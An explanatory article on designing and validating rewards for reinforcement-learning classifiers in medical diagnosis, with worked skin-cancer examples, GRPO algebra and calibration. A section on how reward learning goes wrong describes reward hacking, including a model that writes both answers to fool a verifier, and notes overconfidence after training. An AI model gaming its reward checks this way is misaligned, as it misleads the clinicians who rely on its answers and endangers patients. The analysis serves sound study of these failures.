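# Reward design and validation for reinforcement-learning classifiers in medical diagnosis

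## How a diagnostic classifier learns from reward

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole or a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to assign the case to one of a fixed set of conditions. It learns from past cases with recorded diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, the program answers a case, the training procedure returns a number (the reward), and over many thousands of cases the program shifts towards answers that earn more. The approach became well known through video games, where the game's score supplies the reward. In medicine, a designer has to set the rewards, and can use them to express directly that missing a melanoma is worse than cutting out a harmless mole. However, the rewards may not match the clinical intent, meaning what clinicians and patients want from the classifier, and the designer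 cannot tell from a high total on past cases which features of the image the program used.

### A clinic with 1,000 lesions

Suppose a skin clinic has photographs of 1,000 lesions. Of these, 100 are melanomas, the skin cancer with the highest mortality, and 900 are harmless. For each photograph, the classifier returns either "excise" or "dismiss".

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy. A classifier that flags 90 of the 100 melanomas for excision and dismisses 720 of the 900 harmless lesions has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Of the 270 lesions it sends to surgery, one in three is a melanoma. That proportion depends heavily on prevalence. In a clinic where only 10 lesions in 1,000 were melanomas, the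 same sensitivity and specificity would mean 207 excisions for 9 melanomas, or one in 23.

All of these figures depend on knowing which lesions are melanomas. The classifier's developers have only a reference label for each case, the recorded diagnosis that they treat as true, and the quality of these labels varies. The 1,511 test photographs in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* by Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) have labels of four kinds: a pathologist's examination of tissue for 786, more than 18 months of repeat imaging without change for 458, expert agreement for 260 inconspicuous lesions that had not been removed, and a specialised microscope image for the remaining 7.

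Developers divide the labelled cases before training starts. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common split: about 70% of the cases form a training set, from which the classifier learns, 20% form a validation set for choosing between configurations, and 10% form a test set that developers don't use until the end. This split guards against overfitting, in which a classifier does very well on the cases it learned from but poorly on new ones. Cases from a single hospital can share peculiarities that the split doesn't guard against, so developers also need external validation, a test on patients from hospitals or periods that supplied no training data.

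### Learning from a label and learning from a score

Nearly all of this also applies to supervised learning, the older and more common way to train a classifier. A supervised classifier assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and a formula called the loss function compares those probabilities with the reference label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled diagnosis. If the lesion is a melanoma and the classifier gave melanoma a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters to reduce the loss. The classifier makes no choices during training, and somebody turns its probabilities into decisions afterwards, for instance by excising every lesion above a certain probability of melanoma.

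Reinforcement learning scores the answer the classifier chose. If it answers "dismiss" for a melanoma, it might receive −1, which shows only that this answer was wrong. That is enough to identify the right answer when there are two options, but with seven possible diagnoses, six candidates remain.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek about training language models on mathematics, gives a formula for the exact relation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods calculate the parameter change that would make an output more probable, then multiply it by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply the outputs and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the outputs are the model's own attempts and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

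Learning from reward differs less from learning from labels in diagnosis than in game playing. A game-playing program receives a reward only for the moves it tries. In diagnosis, a designer who has the reference label for a case can look up the reward for every possible answer in a reward table, which lists the reward for each pair of true condition and chosen answer.

### States, actions and a problem with one step

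*Reinforcement Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the terms of reinforcement learning for medical readers. The state is what the learner observes at a given moment, and an action is something it can do. The policy is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The return is the total of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected (average) return.

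In the skin clinic, the state is a photograph, the actions are "excise" and "dismiss", and the reward table has four entries. In this example, the table gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and 30% of lesions that look like the one in the photograph are melanoma. Excising averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, dismissing averages +0.4, and choosing by coin toss averages zero. The best policy under this table therefore dismisses every such lesion, including the 30% that are melanoma.

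Classifying a single image is a one-step problem, called a contextual bandit, because the next photograph belongs to another patient and does not depend on the classifier's answer. The expected return is therefore just the expected reward for one answer, so the calculation needed no discount factor. In chess, by contrast, each move changes the position for the next one.

Hu and colleagues observed that image classification is hard to state as a control problem, and that most teams had applied reinforcement learning around the classifier, for example to choose its settings or select its training images. In their 2022 survey, they found only two papers that used it for the classification itself, both by Stember and Shalu. Those papers created an artificial sequence in which the program was shown a brain scan under a coloured overlay and answered "normal" or "tumour". A right answer scored +1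 and turned the overlay green, while a wrong one scored −1 and turned it red. The answer changed only the colour of the next state, not the scan itself. Barata and colleagues grouped skin images into episodes of between 12 and 250 images and found that the length made only a marginal difference, as one would expect if the answers do not affect each other.

### Q-learning and policy gradients

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. The program starts with poor estimates. After each action, it moves its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Since no table could hold an entry for every possible photograph, a deep Q-network uses a neural network to produce the estimates. In a one-step problem there is no next state to consider, so the network learns to predict the reward for each answer.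 For the photograph above, those rewards are −0.4 for "excise" and +0.4 for "dismiss". The finished classifier gives the answer with the highest estimate. During training it must also try answers with lower estimates, or its estimates for them would never improve. Barata and colleagues, who trained a deep Q-network on top of a supervised classifier, set this exploration rate at 0.2, so the network chose about one action in five at random.

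Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without such estimates. The program draws an answer at random according to its current probabilities, and the training procedure makes that answer more or less probable in proportion to the reward. If every reward is positive, every answer drawn becomes more probable, including the mediocre ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly the policy's expected reward on that case. The difference is the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as how much better an action is than the average in that state. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard method for language models, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the baseline.

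*DeepSeekMath* introduced a substitute that needs less computation, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has become the usual choice for medical vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. GRPO draws several replies to the same question and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) sets out a version for medical images in which a reply scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, with a penalty if the reply is malformed.

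Suppose a model writes eight well-formed replies about a melanoma and two give the correct answer, "excise". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct reply has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the two correct replies more probable and the other six less so. If all eight replies are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the diagnosis from that case. When the reward depends only on the final verdict, every word of a reply receives the same advantage, so an irrelevant description of the lesion is reinforced as much as the correct verdict that follows it. To keep training stable, the algorithm caps how much one update can gain by changing a reply's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

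GRPO can therefore only strengthen correct answers that the model already sometimes produces. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds in practice. The study turned image-classification tasks into multiple-choice questions and compared two measures: the accuracy of a model's single default answer, and the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was right. The results fit the mechanism. Reinforcement learning mainly raised the first measure, and the second limited how much it could rise. Training on one kind of image did little for a very different kind. The experiments used two starting points from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, so larger models may behave differently. The second measure is also generous, since a model guessing evenly among four options would choose the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the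 time.

### Research uses and clinical use

Reinforcement learning is used in diagnosis in several ways. The simplest is a classifier with a reward table, such as the skin-cancer model of Barata and colleagues. Other programs search an image. Hu and colleagues describe one that moves step by step through a scan towards an anatomical landmark, earning a reward for each step that brings it closer, and another that shifts and resizes a box until it encloses a breast lesion. These tasks are truly sequential, because each move determines what information the program receives next. The same is true of choosing which question to ask a patient or which test to order. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists work on symptom-based diagnosis, early lung cancer and heart tracings, and repeatedly notes doubts about how the methods would perform in real clinics.

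The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model, called the verifier, automatically checks each answer against a reference. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, says RLVR is attractive mainly because it needs no human annotation during training. Someone must still supply the reference answers, however. The survey also describes several medical vision-language models trained with RLVR.

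Hardly any of this has reached patients. Basile and colleagues report that most of the diagnostic AI approved by regulators is based on supervised learning, while reinforcement learning is still at a conceptual or early experimental stage. They attribute this to the danger of trial and error on live patients. That danger matters for drug dosing, but much less for a classifier that makes its errors on stored photographs. A likelier reason in diagnosis is that labelled images already suit supervised learning.

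Official records do not establish the exact proportions. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. However, the agency's list does not record how a device learned, and authorisation does not prove that hospitals use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, a category that includes vision-language models that answer in free text. MedTech Dive reported the same when the agency's count of AI devices had passed 1,500.

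### How learning from reward goes wrong

If the reward in the clinic example is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the classifier described earlier, which finds 90 melanomas and leaves 720 harmless lesions alone, averages 0.81. A classifier that dismisses every lesion averages 0.90 and finds no cancer. This is reward misspecification, which means that the reward ranks some behaviour differently from the clinical intent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a failure of the reward to preserve the true objective's order of preference. Training on this reward may not produce a classifier that dismisses every lesion, since excising earns a higher average reward whenever melanoma is the more likely diagnosis. But it would still teach the classifier to dismiss a lesion with a 40% chance of being melanoma.

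Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score higher without doing the intended task better. If a verifier accepted any reply that contained the correct word, a model could get full marks by writing both "excise" and "dismiss" every time. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter formal definition, which requires performance on the true objective to get worse. They point out that RLVR, though objective, checks only the final answer, which leaves room for guesses and invented reasoning.

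A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict it elsewhere. Basile and colleagues give the example of a network that could learn the artefacts of one hospital's scanner instead of the signs of heart disease. In the skin clinic, the shortcut might be the ink that a surgeon draws around suspicious moles. Supervised classifiers are just as prone to learning shortcuts, because using the ink to predict the label reduces their loss, just as it increases the reward in reinforcement learning.

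Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong aim in new conditions. If surgeons at a second clinic circled moles for some other reason, a policy that had learned to detect ink would still detect it accurately, but its diagnoses would be wrong. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the concepts closely related to reward hacking, but the two need different fixes. For reward hacking, as with the verifier that accepts both answers, the fix is a better rule. In the ink example, the reward was already given only for correct diagnoses, so the fix would be to include melanomas without ink and harmless moles with it in the training data.

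## Choosing rewards for right and wrong diagnoses

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a missed melanoma and a needless excision as equally bad. A designer who thinks the miss is worse has to say how much worse. Suppose the skin clinic's doctors settle on 20 to 1 and give correct answers a reward of 0:

| True condition | Reward for "excise" | Reward for "dismiss" |
|---|---|---|
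| Melanoma | 0 | −20 |
| Harmless | −1 | 0 |

Under this table, the classifier that dismisses all 1,000 lesions averages −2 per lesion. The one that finds 90 of the 100 melanomas but also removes 180 harmless lesions averages −0.38. Under the plain reward, the first classifier scored higher.

### The best answer for one lesion

The classifier never sees the true condition of a new lesion. At best it has p(c | image), the probability of each condition c given the image. If R(c, a) is the reward for answer a when the true condition is c, the expected reward of that answer is

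Σ p(c | image) × R(c, a),

where the sum runs over all the conditions. The best policy gives the answer with the largest sum. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the same rule in terms of costs and points out a consequence that can look odd: it may be right to act as if one condition is present when another is more probable.

With two answers, the rule reduces to a decision threshold. Let A be the gap between the right and the wrong answer on a melanoma, here 20, and let B be the same gap on a harmless lesion, here 1. If p is the probability of melanoma, excising is better when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

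p > B / (A + B) = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If the reward is −20 for dismissing a melanoma, −1 for excising a benign lesion, and 0 for a correct decision, then excising a lesion with a 10% chance of being melanoma has a higher expected reward (0.9 × (−1) = −0.9) than dismissing it (0.1 × (−20) = −2). A plain reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one favors dismissing the same lesion, with an expected reward of 0.9 for dismissing and 0.1 for excising.

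Medicine has long had a version of this calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic form, which assigns a utility to each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, diseased or healthy) and finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. A two-by-two reward table contains the same four utilities, used as rewards to train the classifier.

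Only the ratio of A to B affects the threshold. A reward of +20 for finding a melanoma and 0 for missing one would lead to the same decisions as the table above, because A would still be 20. Elkan notes that a two-by-two table has only one degree of freedom that affects decisions.

Larger tables are harder to judge by eye. Suppose the clinic adds a third answer, "monitor", with a penalty of 0.2 for a harmless lesion and 5 for a melanoma because of the delay. The rule then dismisses lesions with a melanoma probability below 1.3%, monitors those between 1.3% and 13.8%, and excises the rest. Several people interviewed for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* suggested a similar arrangement, with further assessment for lesions near the threshold. But if the penalty for monitoring a harmless lesion is 0.8, monitoring is never the best answer, even though the penalty is still lower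 than the one for excising a harmless lesion. A designer could therefore remove an option without noticing.

### Putting numbers on harm

The 20-to-1 ratio is invented, and real ratios are hard to obtain. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) tried one way to get them with 95 postgraduate students who had worked in healthcare. Each group listed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and discussed how much each harm mattered. Each participant then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to needless action equals B / (A + B), which is the threshold. Someone who held the 20-to-1 view would give just under 5 points to needless excision.

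The answers depended on the method. When deciding when to treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis, one class reached a threshold of 51% by dividing points, but its decisions on written patient cases implied a threshold of 36%. In a reward table, the first threshold makes a missed case about as bad as a needless treatment, and the second makes it 1.8 times as bad. Two classes that used the points method on a question about HIV treatment arrived at 24% and 46%. Uncertainty of this size also matters in the skin clinic, where a ratio of 10 to 1 would put the threshold at 9.1% and a ratio of 40 to 1 would put it at 2.4%.

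A designer can also easily count a harm twice. Jacobs and colleagues asked only about harms, because the harm of withholding a correct treatment already includes the benefit of giving it. A designer who gives +20 for finding a melanoma and −20 for missing one, but leaves the harmless row at 0 and −1, doubles A to 40 and halves the threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

Developers often pick reward values by hand. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that flag medical scenarios as unsafe for a patient, describes a reward that subtracts 1.0 when the model calls an unsafe case safe and 0.3 for each spurious flag. The developers set every weight this way and added these two penalties after an initial run.

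A low threshold also changes what the classifier's answer means. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* examined the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The AI had high sensitivity for skin cancer, but its diagnosis matched the final pathology in only 28.6% of cases. Poor photographs may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the AI may report "melanoma" for a lesion it considers 95% likely to be benign, which implies a 5% threshold, close to the 4.8% in the example. Each hospital trust can have this threshold altered to suit its attitude to risk. A dermatologist who takes "melanoma" on the screen to mean the most probable diagnosis would be misreading it.

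### Weighting by rarity

Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, based their rewards on the number of cases in each class, which requires no judgement about harm. A right answer earns +1 on the rare class and +L on the common one, and a wrong answer earns −1 or −L, where L lies between 0 and 1. The gaps between the rewards for right and wrong answers are then 2 and 2L, so the threshold is L / (1 + L). Lin and colleagues got their best results when L equalled the number of rare cases divided by the number of common ones. In the skin clinic that is 100/900, or 1/9, which gives a threshold of 10%. This threshold equals the prevalence, as it would for any class sizes, so a classifier with this reward flags every case that is more likely than average to be diseased.

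The result depends partly on how Lin and colleagues scored their classifiers. Their main measure, the G-mean, is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so it gives both classes equal weight however few cases one has. On this measure, their method came first in 22 of 23 comparisons, and an ordinary network with an adjusted threshold came first in the other. They tested the classifiers on film reviews and small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, not on medical data.

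Their training procedure also penalized misses in a second, less visible way. An episode ended as soon as the program misclassified a rare case, so the program lost the rewards for later cases. This hardly matters with their discount factor of 0.1, but with a factor of 0.9, a nearly perfect classifier in the skin clinic would lose so much future reward by missing a melanoma that the threshold would drop from 10% to about 5.5%.

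Weighting by rarity matches weighting by harm only when the ratio of common to rare cases equals the ratio of the harms. With harms of 20 to 1, that happens at a prevalence of 1/21, or about 4.8%. At the clinic's prevalence of 10%, a lesion with a 7% chance of melanoma is below the rarity threshold but above the harm threshold. Missing a melanoma is equally bad at any prevalence, yet the rarity threshold would fall to 1% if the developers collected another 9,000 harmless photographs, and would be 50% in a referral hospital where half the lesions were melanomas.

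With more than two conditions, the mismatch can be worse, because some rare conditions are harmless. Barata and colleagues' test set has 171 melanomas and 35 vascular lesions, which are benign. Weights inversely proportional to those counts would penalize an error on a vascular lesion almost five times as heavily as an error on a melanoma.

Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, applied rarity weighting to clinical data. One task was to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four British hospital groups. Their classifier had the best G-mean at three of the four, but at all four its AUROC was lower than that of each of the six supervised models. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, regardless of threshold. The reinforcement-learning classifier was therefore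 somewhat worse at separating diseased patients from healthy ones, and its better G-mean came from where its threshold fell. Yang and colleagues had adjusted the thresholds of all the models, aiming for a sensitivity of 90%. In a second task, with five kinds of acute illness in intensive care, their method reached an average sensitivity of 74.8%, against 74.4% for a supervised model with class weights.

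### The skin-cancer experiment

Barata and colleagues ran the most complete test of a harm-based reward table. They started with a supervised network trained on 10,015 images of seven conditions: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a more common and less deadly cancer), a precancerous condition and four benign ones. Although its loss function gave rare classes more weight, the network recognised only 61.4% of the melanomas in a test set of images from six countries.

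Three of the study's authors, all dermatologists, then agreed on a table that set a reward for each combination of true condition and diagnosis. A small Q-network learned from these rewards. Its inputs were the supervised network's seven probabilities and internal description of the image. It never processed the photographs themselves, so it could only make different use of the information the supervised network had already extracted.

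Sensitivity for melanoma rose to 79.5%, which means the model identified 136 of the 171 melanomas, up from about 105. Most of the gain came from melanomas that the supervised model had called ordinary moles. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from just under 80% to 87.1%. Barata and colleagues report an average accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 77.8% for the supervised model. That must be an average over the seven conditions, because total wrong diagnoses rose from 298 to 333. We should expect such a rise when a reward table penalises some errors more than others, because the model makes fewer serious mistakes but adds a larger number of minor ones.

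The new model's answers were also less confident. Barata and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits when all the probability is on one diagnosis and 2.8 bits when seven diagnoses are equally likely. The median rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits overall, and from 1.13 to 1.81 bits among wrong answers. They interpret this as a reduction in overconfidence, and it may be, but a Q-network estimates rewards, and the spread of those estimates depends on the scale of the reward table. Higher entropy also doesn't mean that diagnoses given a 30% probability are right 30% of the time. To give accurate probabilities, a model needs a reward designed for that purpose.

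Next, 89 dermatologists diagnosed test images online, first alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 68.0% without help to 75.3% with the supervised model and 79.9% with the reinforcement-learning model. For melanoma, the figures were 62.4%, 69.4% and 83.9%. The share of cases in which the dermatologists chose the best treatment also rose, from 57.4% to 61.7% and 65.3%. These are large effects, though the conditions favoured a model that is more inclined to diagnose melanoma. Each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, nearly twice their share of the full test set, and no patient underwent the excisions that the dermatologists chose.

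Finally, Barata and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning was necessary. They had ten experts supply reward tables and probability thresholds for three clinical scenarios. They then compared a Q-network trained on the rewards, the supervised model with the experts' thresholds, and a naive version that acted on that model's most probable diagnosis.

| Scenario and measure | Naive | Adjusted threshold | Reinforcement learning |
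|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or excise: malignant lesions excised | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Dismiss or excise: melanomas excised | 68.4% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Local treatment added: malignant lesions mismanaged | 21.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| High-risk patients, monitoring added: melanomas excised, of 55 | 5 | 14 | 34 |
| High-risk patients, monitoring added: patients with more than three benign lesions removed, of 524 | 2 | 13 | 23 |

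In the first scenario, the two adjusted models performed about equally, and the difference in melanomas excised was not statistically significant. In the second, the supervised model with thresholds did clearly better, mismanaging about 16 of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, compared with about 41 for the reinforcement-learning model. This measure leaves out benign lesions, and a low enough threshold can always catch more cancers by overtreating benign ones.

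The third scenario is the best evidence for reinforcement learning. The patients had many moles, and their 55 melanomas were all at a very early stage. The reinforcement-learning model excised 34 melanomas and monitored 11. When Barata and colleagues lowered the supervised model's excision threshold to the lowest value any expert had given, that model excised 27 melanomas and removed more than three benign lesions from each of 98 patients. The reinforcement-learning model achieved its result partly by monitoring 3,045 benign lesions, 41.6% of the total. Barata and colleagues say that expert clinicians handle such patients this way.

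But the comparison was uneven. The reinforcement-learning model learned from this group of patients by cross-validation, training on most of them and being scored on the rest, in rotation. The supervised model had learned from a different collection. The reinforcement-learning model also received each lesion's features relative to the average of that patient's other lesions, which is useful when a person has dozens of similar moles. A supervised model could be given the same training cases and relative features.

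### Reward table or adjusted threshold

In theory, the two methods should perform equally well. A Q-network learns to estimate expected rewards, which can also be calculated directly from the reward table and a supervised model's probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, both methods will give the same answers.

Inconsistency in the experts' numbers may explain the gap in the second scenario. Every reward table implies a threshold, but an expert's stated thresholds didn't have to match those implied by the same expert's rewards, and Jacobs and colleagues found that people give different thresholds when the question takes a different form. A fairer test of the learning method would use the same reward table to train a Q-network and to calculate expected rewards from the supervised model's probabilities. Barata and colleagues didn't report that comparison, but they found that changing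 the reward table made little difference or made results worse, which is awkward for a method whose main attraction is that people can steer it by changing the table.

Thresholds are also easier to change. If the clinic decides that a missed melanoma is 30 times as bad as a needless excision, it can change the threshold immediately, but it has to retrain the reinforcement-learning model. Barata and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that reinforcement learning is "not necessarily the best solution". In 2001, Elkan reached a similar view about the standard classifiers of the time and recommended that developers train on the data as given and work out the decisions afterwards.

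Separate probabilities also make it easier to move a classifier to a new clinic. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when only the prevalence changes. Suppose a classifier was trained in the clinic where 10% of lesions were melanomas and is now used in one where 1% are. A lesion that it rates at 10% has a 1% chance of being melanoma there, so the clinic should dismiss it. On the classifier's original scale, the threshold for excision rises from 4.8% to about 35%. A policy trained on the old mix of patients would keep using the old threshold until someone retrained it or recovered the probabilities from its reward estimates.

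### When GRPO cancels the table

The case for making the reward reflect the harm of each error is stronger for vision-language models, because they don't automatically give a probability that a clinic could compare with a threshold. However, the standard form of GRPO, the usual method for training these models, removes the difference in reward between more and less harmful errors.

Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, worked through the algebra for an advertising system at Microsoft, and it applies equally to diagnosis. The true condition of any one training image is fixed, so with two possible answers the replies about it can earn only two different rewards. If k of G replies earn the better reward, their advantage is √((G − k)/k), and that of the others is −√(k/(G − k)). Neither expression includes the size of the penalty, so in a group with two right replies out of eight,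 the right replies get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 20 or 1.

As a result, if one in ten similar-looking lesions is a melanoma, the melanoma pushes the model towards "excise" exactly as hard as each harmless lesion pushes it towards "dismiss", and the nine harmless lesions outweigh it. The effective threshold for excision therefore returns to a 50% probability of melanoma, whatever rewards the table contains.

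Zuo and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the group's average but skip the division by the standard deviation. With the 20-to-1 table, in a group with two right replies, the right and wrong replies then get advantages of +15 and −5 for a melanoma, and +0.75 and −0.25 for a harmless lesion. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) independently finds the same cancellation for rewards with two values, and the same way to avoid it. In the advertising system, where an unwanted advertisement was penalized twice as heavily as a missed opportunity, the resulting model had a 39% lower false-positive rate than a prompted GPT-5, with no loss of true positives. Zuo and colleagues did not report a comparison with standard GRPO, so the case for skipping the division rests on the algebra.

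Another option is to apply the weights after the division. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *QoQ-Med* for a medical model that reads scans, photographs and heart tracings. They increased the advantages for types of image that were scarce in the data and for questions that the model usually got wrong. They report an average improvement of 43% over GRPO and similar methods in macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally. Weights for harm could be applied at the same point.

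### Whose preferences the table contains

Dermatologists supplied all the numbers in the study by Barata and colleagues. They list the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation and suggest that doctors and patients draw up reward tables together. They also argue that a written table makes the trade-off visible. Patients may well weigh that trade-off differently, since they live with the scar or the missed cancer. Jacobs and colleagues had no patients in their groups either, although their points method would work with patients.

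Later research has not filled this gap. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, reviewed existing methods for training models on preferences and found none that directly handled disagreement between patients and clinicians in a classification task. Their own method makes one prediction from the community's view of a case and another from the physicians' view, and learns by policy gradient how much weight to give each. In simulations, the weight moved towards the physicians when the community's feedback was noisier, and towards the community when the physicians' feedback was more biased. No real patients took part. The method also treats disagreement largely as a matter of which group's feedback is more reliable, although a patient may disagree with her doctor simply because she fears surgery more.

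The table needs the number of needless excisions a patient would accept to avoid one missed melanoma, but surveys of patients have mostly measured other preferences. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* measured how much people cared about cost, waiting time and whether a doctor or an AI examined them. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes two studies that seem to conflict. Patients in a dermatology survey ranked explainability above diagnostic accuracy, but between 86% and 92% of a British citizens' jury preferred accuracy when they had to choose between the two for healthcare. None of these studies provides the number for the table, which is also needed to calculate net benefit, a measure of whether a finished classifier helps patients.

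Even a reward table written with patients would contain a single ratio, and a classifier trained on it would apply that ratio to everyone. Someone with a mole on the face and someone whose mother died of melanoma might reasonably want different thresholds, even if both have a 5% risk. If the classifier reports the probability, each can choose a threshold with a doctor at the appointment.

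## Rewarding accurate confidence

Choosing a threshold with a patient works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the lesions to which it gives a 5% probability of melanoma should be melanomas. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not teach calibration.

Suppose 60% of the lesions that look like a given photograph are melanomas, and the policy answers "melanoma" with probability π. Its expected reward is

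0.6 × π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π.

This is a straight line, so the reward keeps rising until π reaches 1. A policy that answers "melanoma" 60% of the time, matching the true frequency, averages a reward of 0.52, while one that always does averages 0.60. With more than two answers, the expected reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities, and *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) points out that this reward generally favours the most likely answer. A table of harms changes which answer is best, but the policy still does best by putting all its probability on that answer.

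### Overconfidence after training

The following two experiments with language models fit this account, though neither used medical data. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised training with GRPO on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. It measures expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For the smallest model on commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.6% with supervised training and to 73.7% with GRPO, while ECE fell from 29.9% to 7.4% and 24.4%,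 respectively. GRPO's small improvement in ECE came mostly from the higher accuracy, because the model still gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.

In this experiment, GRPO mostly preserved overconfidence that the models already had. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the written reasoning. Once a model has written that an irregular border points to melanoma, the final word "melanoma" is almost certain to follow, so its probability mostly measures agreement with the preceding text. They sampled 64 replies per question from the models before reinforcement learning and found no well-calibrated replies for the training to strengthen.

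### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability gives a worse one.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. As a reward it takes a minus sign. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

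−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is largest when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For the lesion with a 60% chance of melanoma, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.

The logarithmic score, ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, is also strictly proper. With its sign reversed, it is the usual loss for supervised classifiers, so training them rewards accurate probabilities. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Stating 0.9999 for an event that does not happen loses about 1 under the Brier score and 9.2 under the logarithmic score, and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

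### Subtracting the stated probability

A small change to the 1/0 reward makes a policy's own probabilities accurate. The policy draws an answer a with probability p_a, and the reward is c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out the derivation. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. The average policy-gradient update is

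Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a.

Since p_a ∇ log p_a equals ∇p_a, this becomes

Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The last sum is the Brier score added up over all possible answers, so the average update lowers this score and is half the size of its gradient. The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number, so the training procedure must not differentiate the p_a inside it.

If the policy gives the lesion a 90% chance of being melanoma, the answer "melanoma" has an average reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and "harmless" has an average reward of 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. Training therefore moves probability towards "harmless" until the policy gives melanoma a 60% chance, where both answers have an average reward of zero.

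When the reference label is known, a developer can minimise the Brier score or the logarithmic loss directly. Antunes and colleagues prefer this because it has the same optimum without the noise of sampling answers. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained the same non-medical decision model once with a supervised loss and once with a reward after a short supervised warm-up. Accuracy was similar, at 72.0% with the supervised loss and 71.7% with the reward, and the ECE was lower with the reward (0.076 versus 0.093). However, the rewarded model gave a firm answer to 21.6% of questions that lacked the evidence for one, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model.

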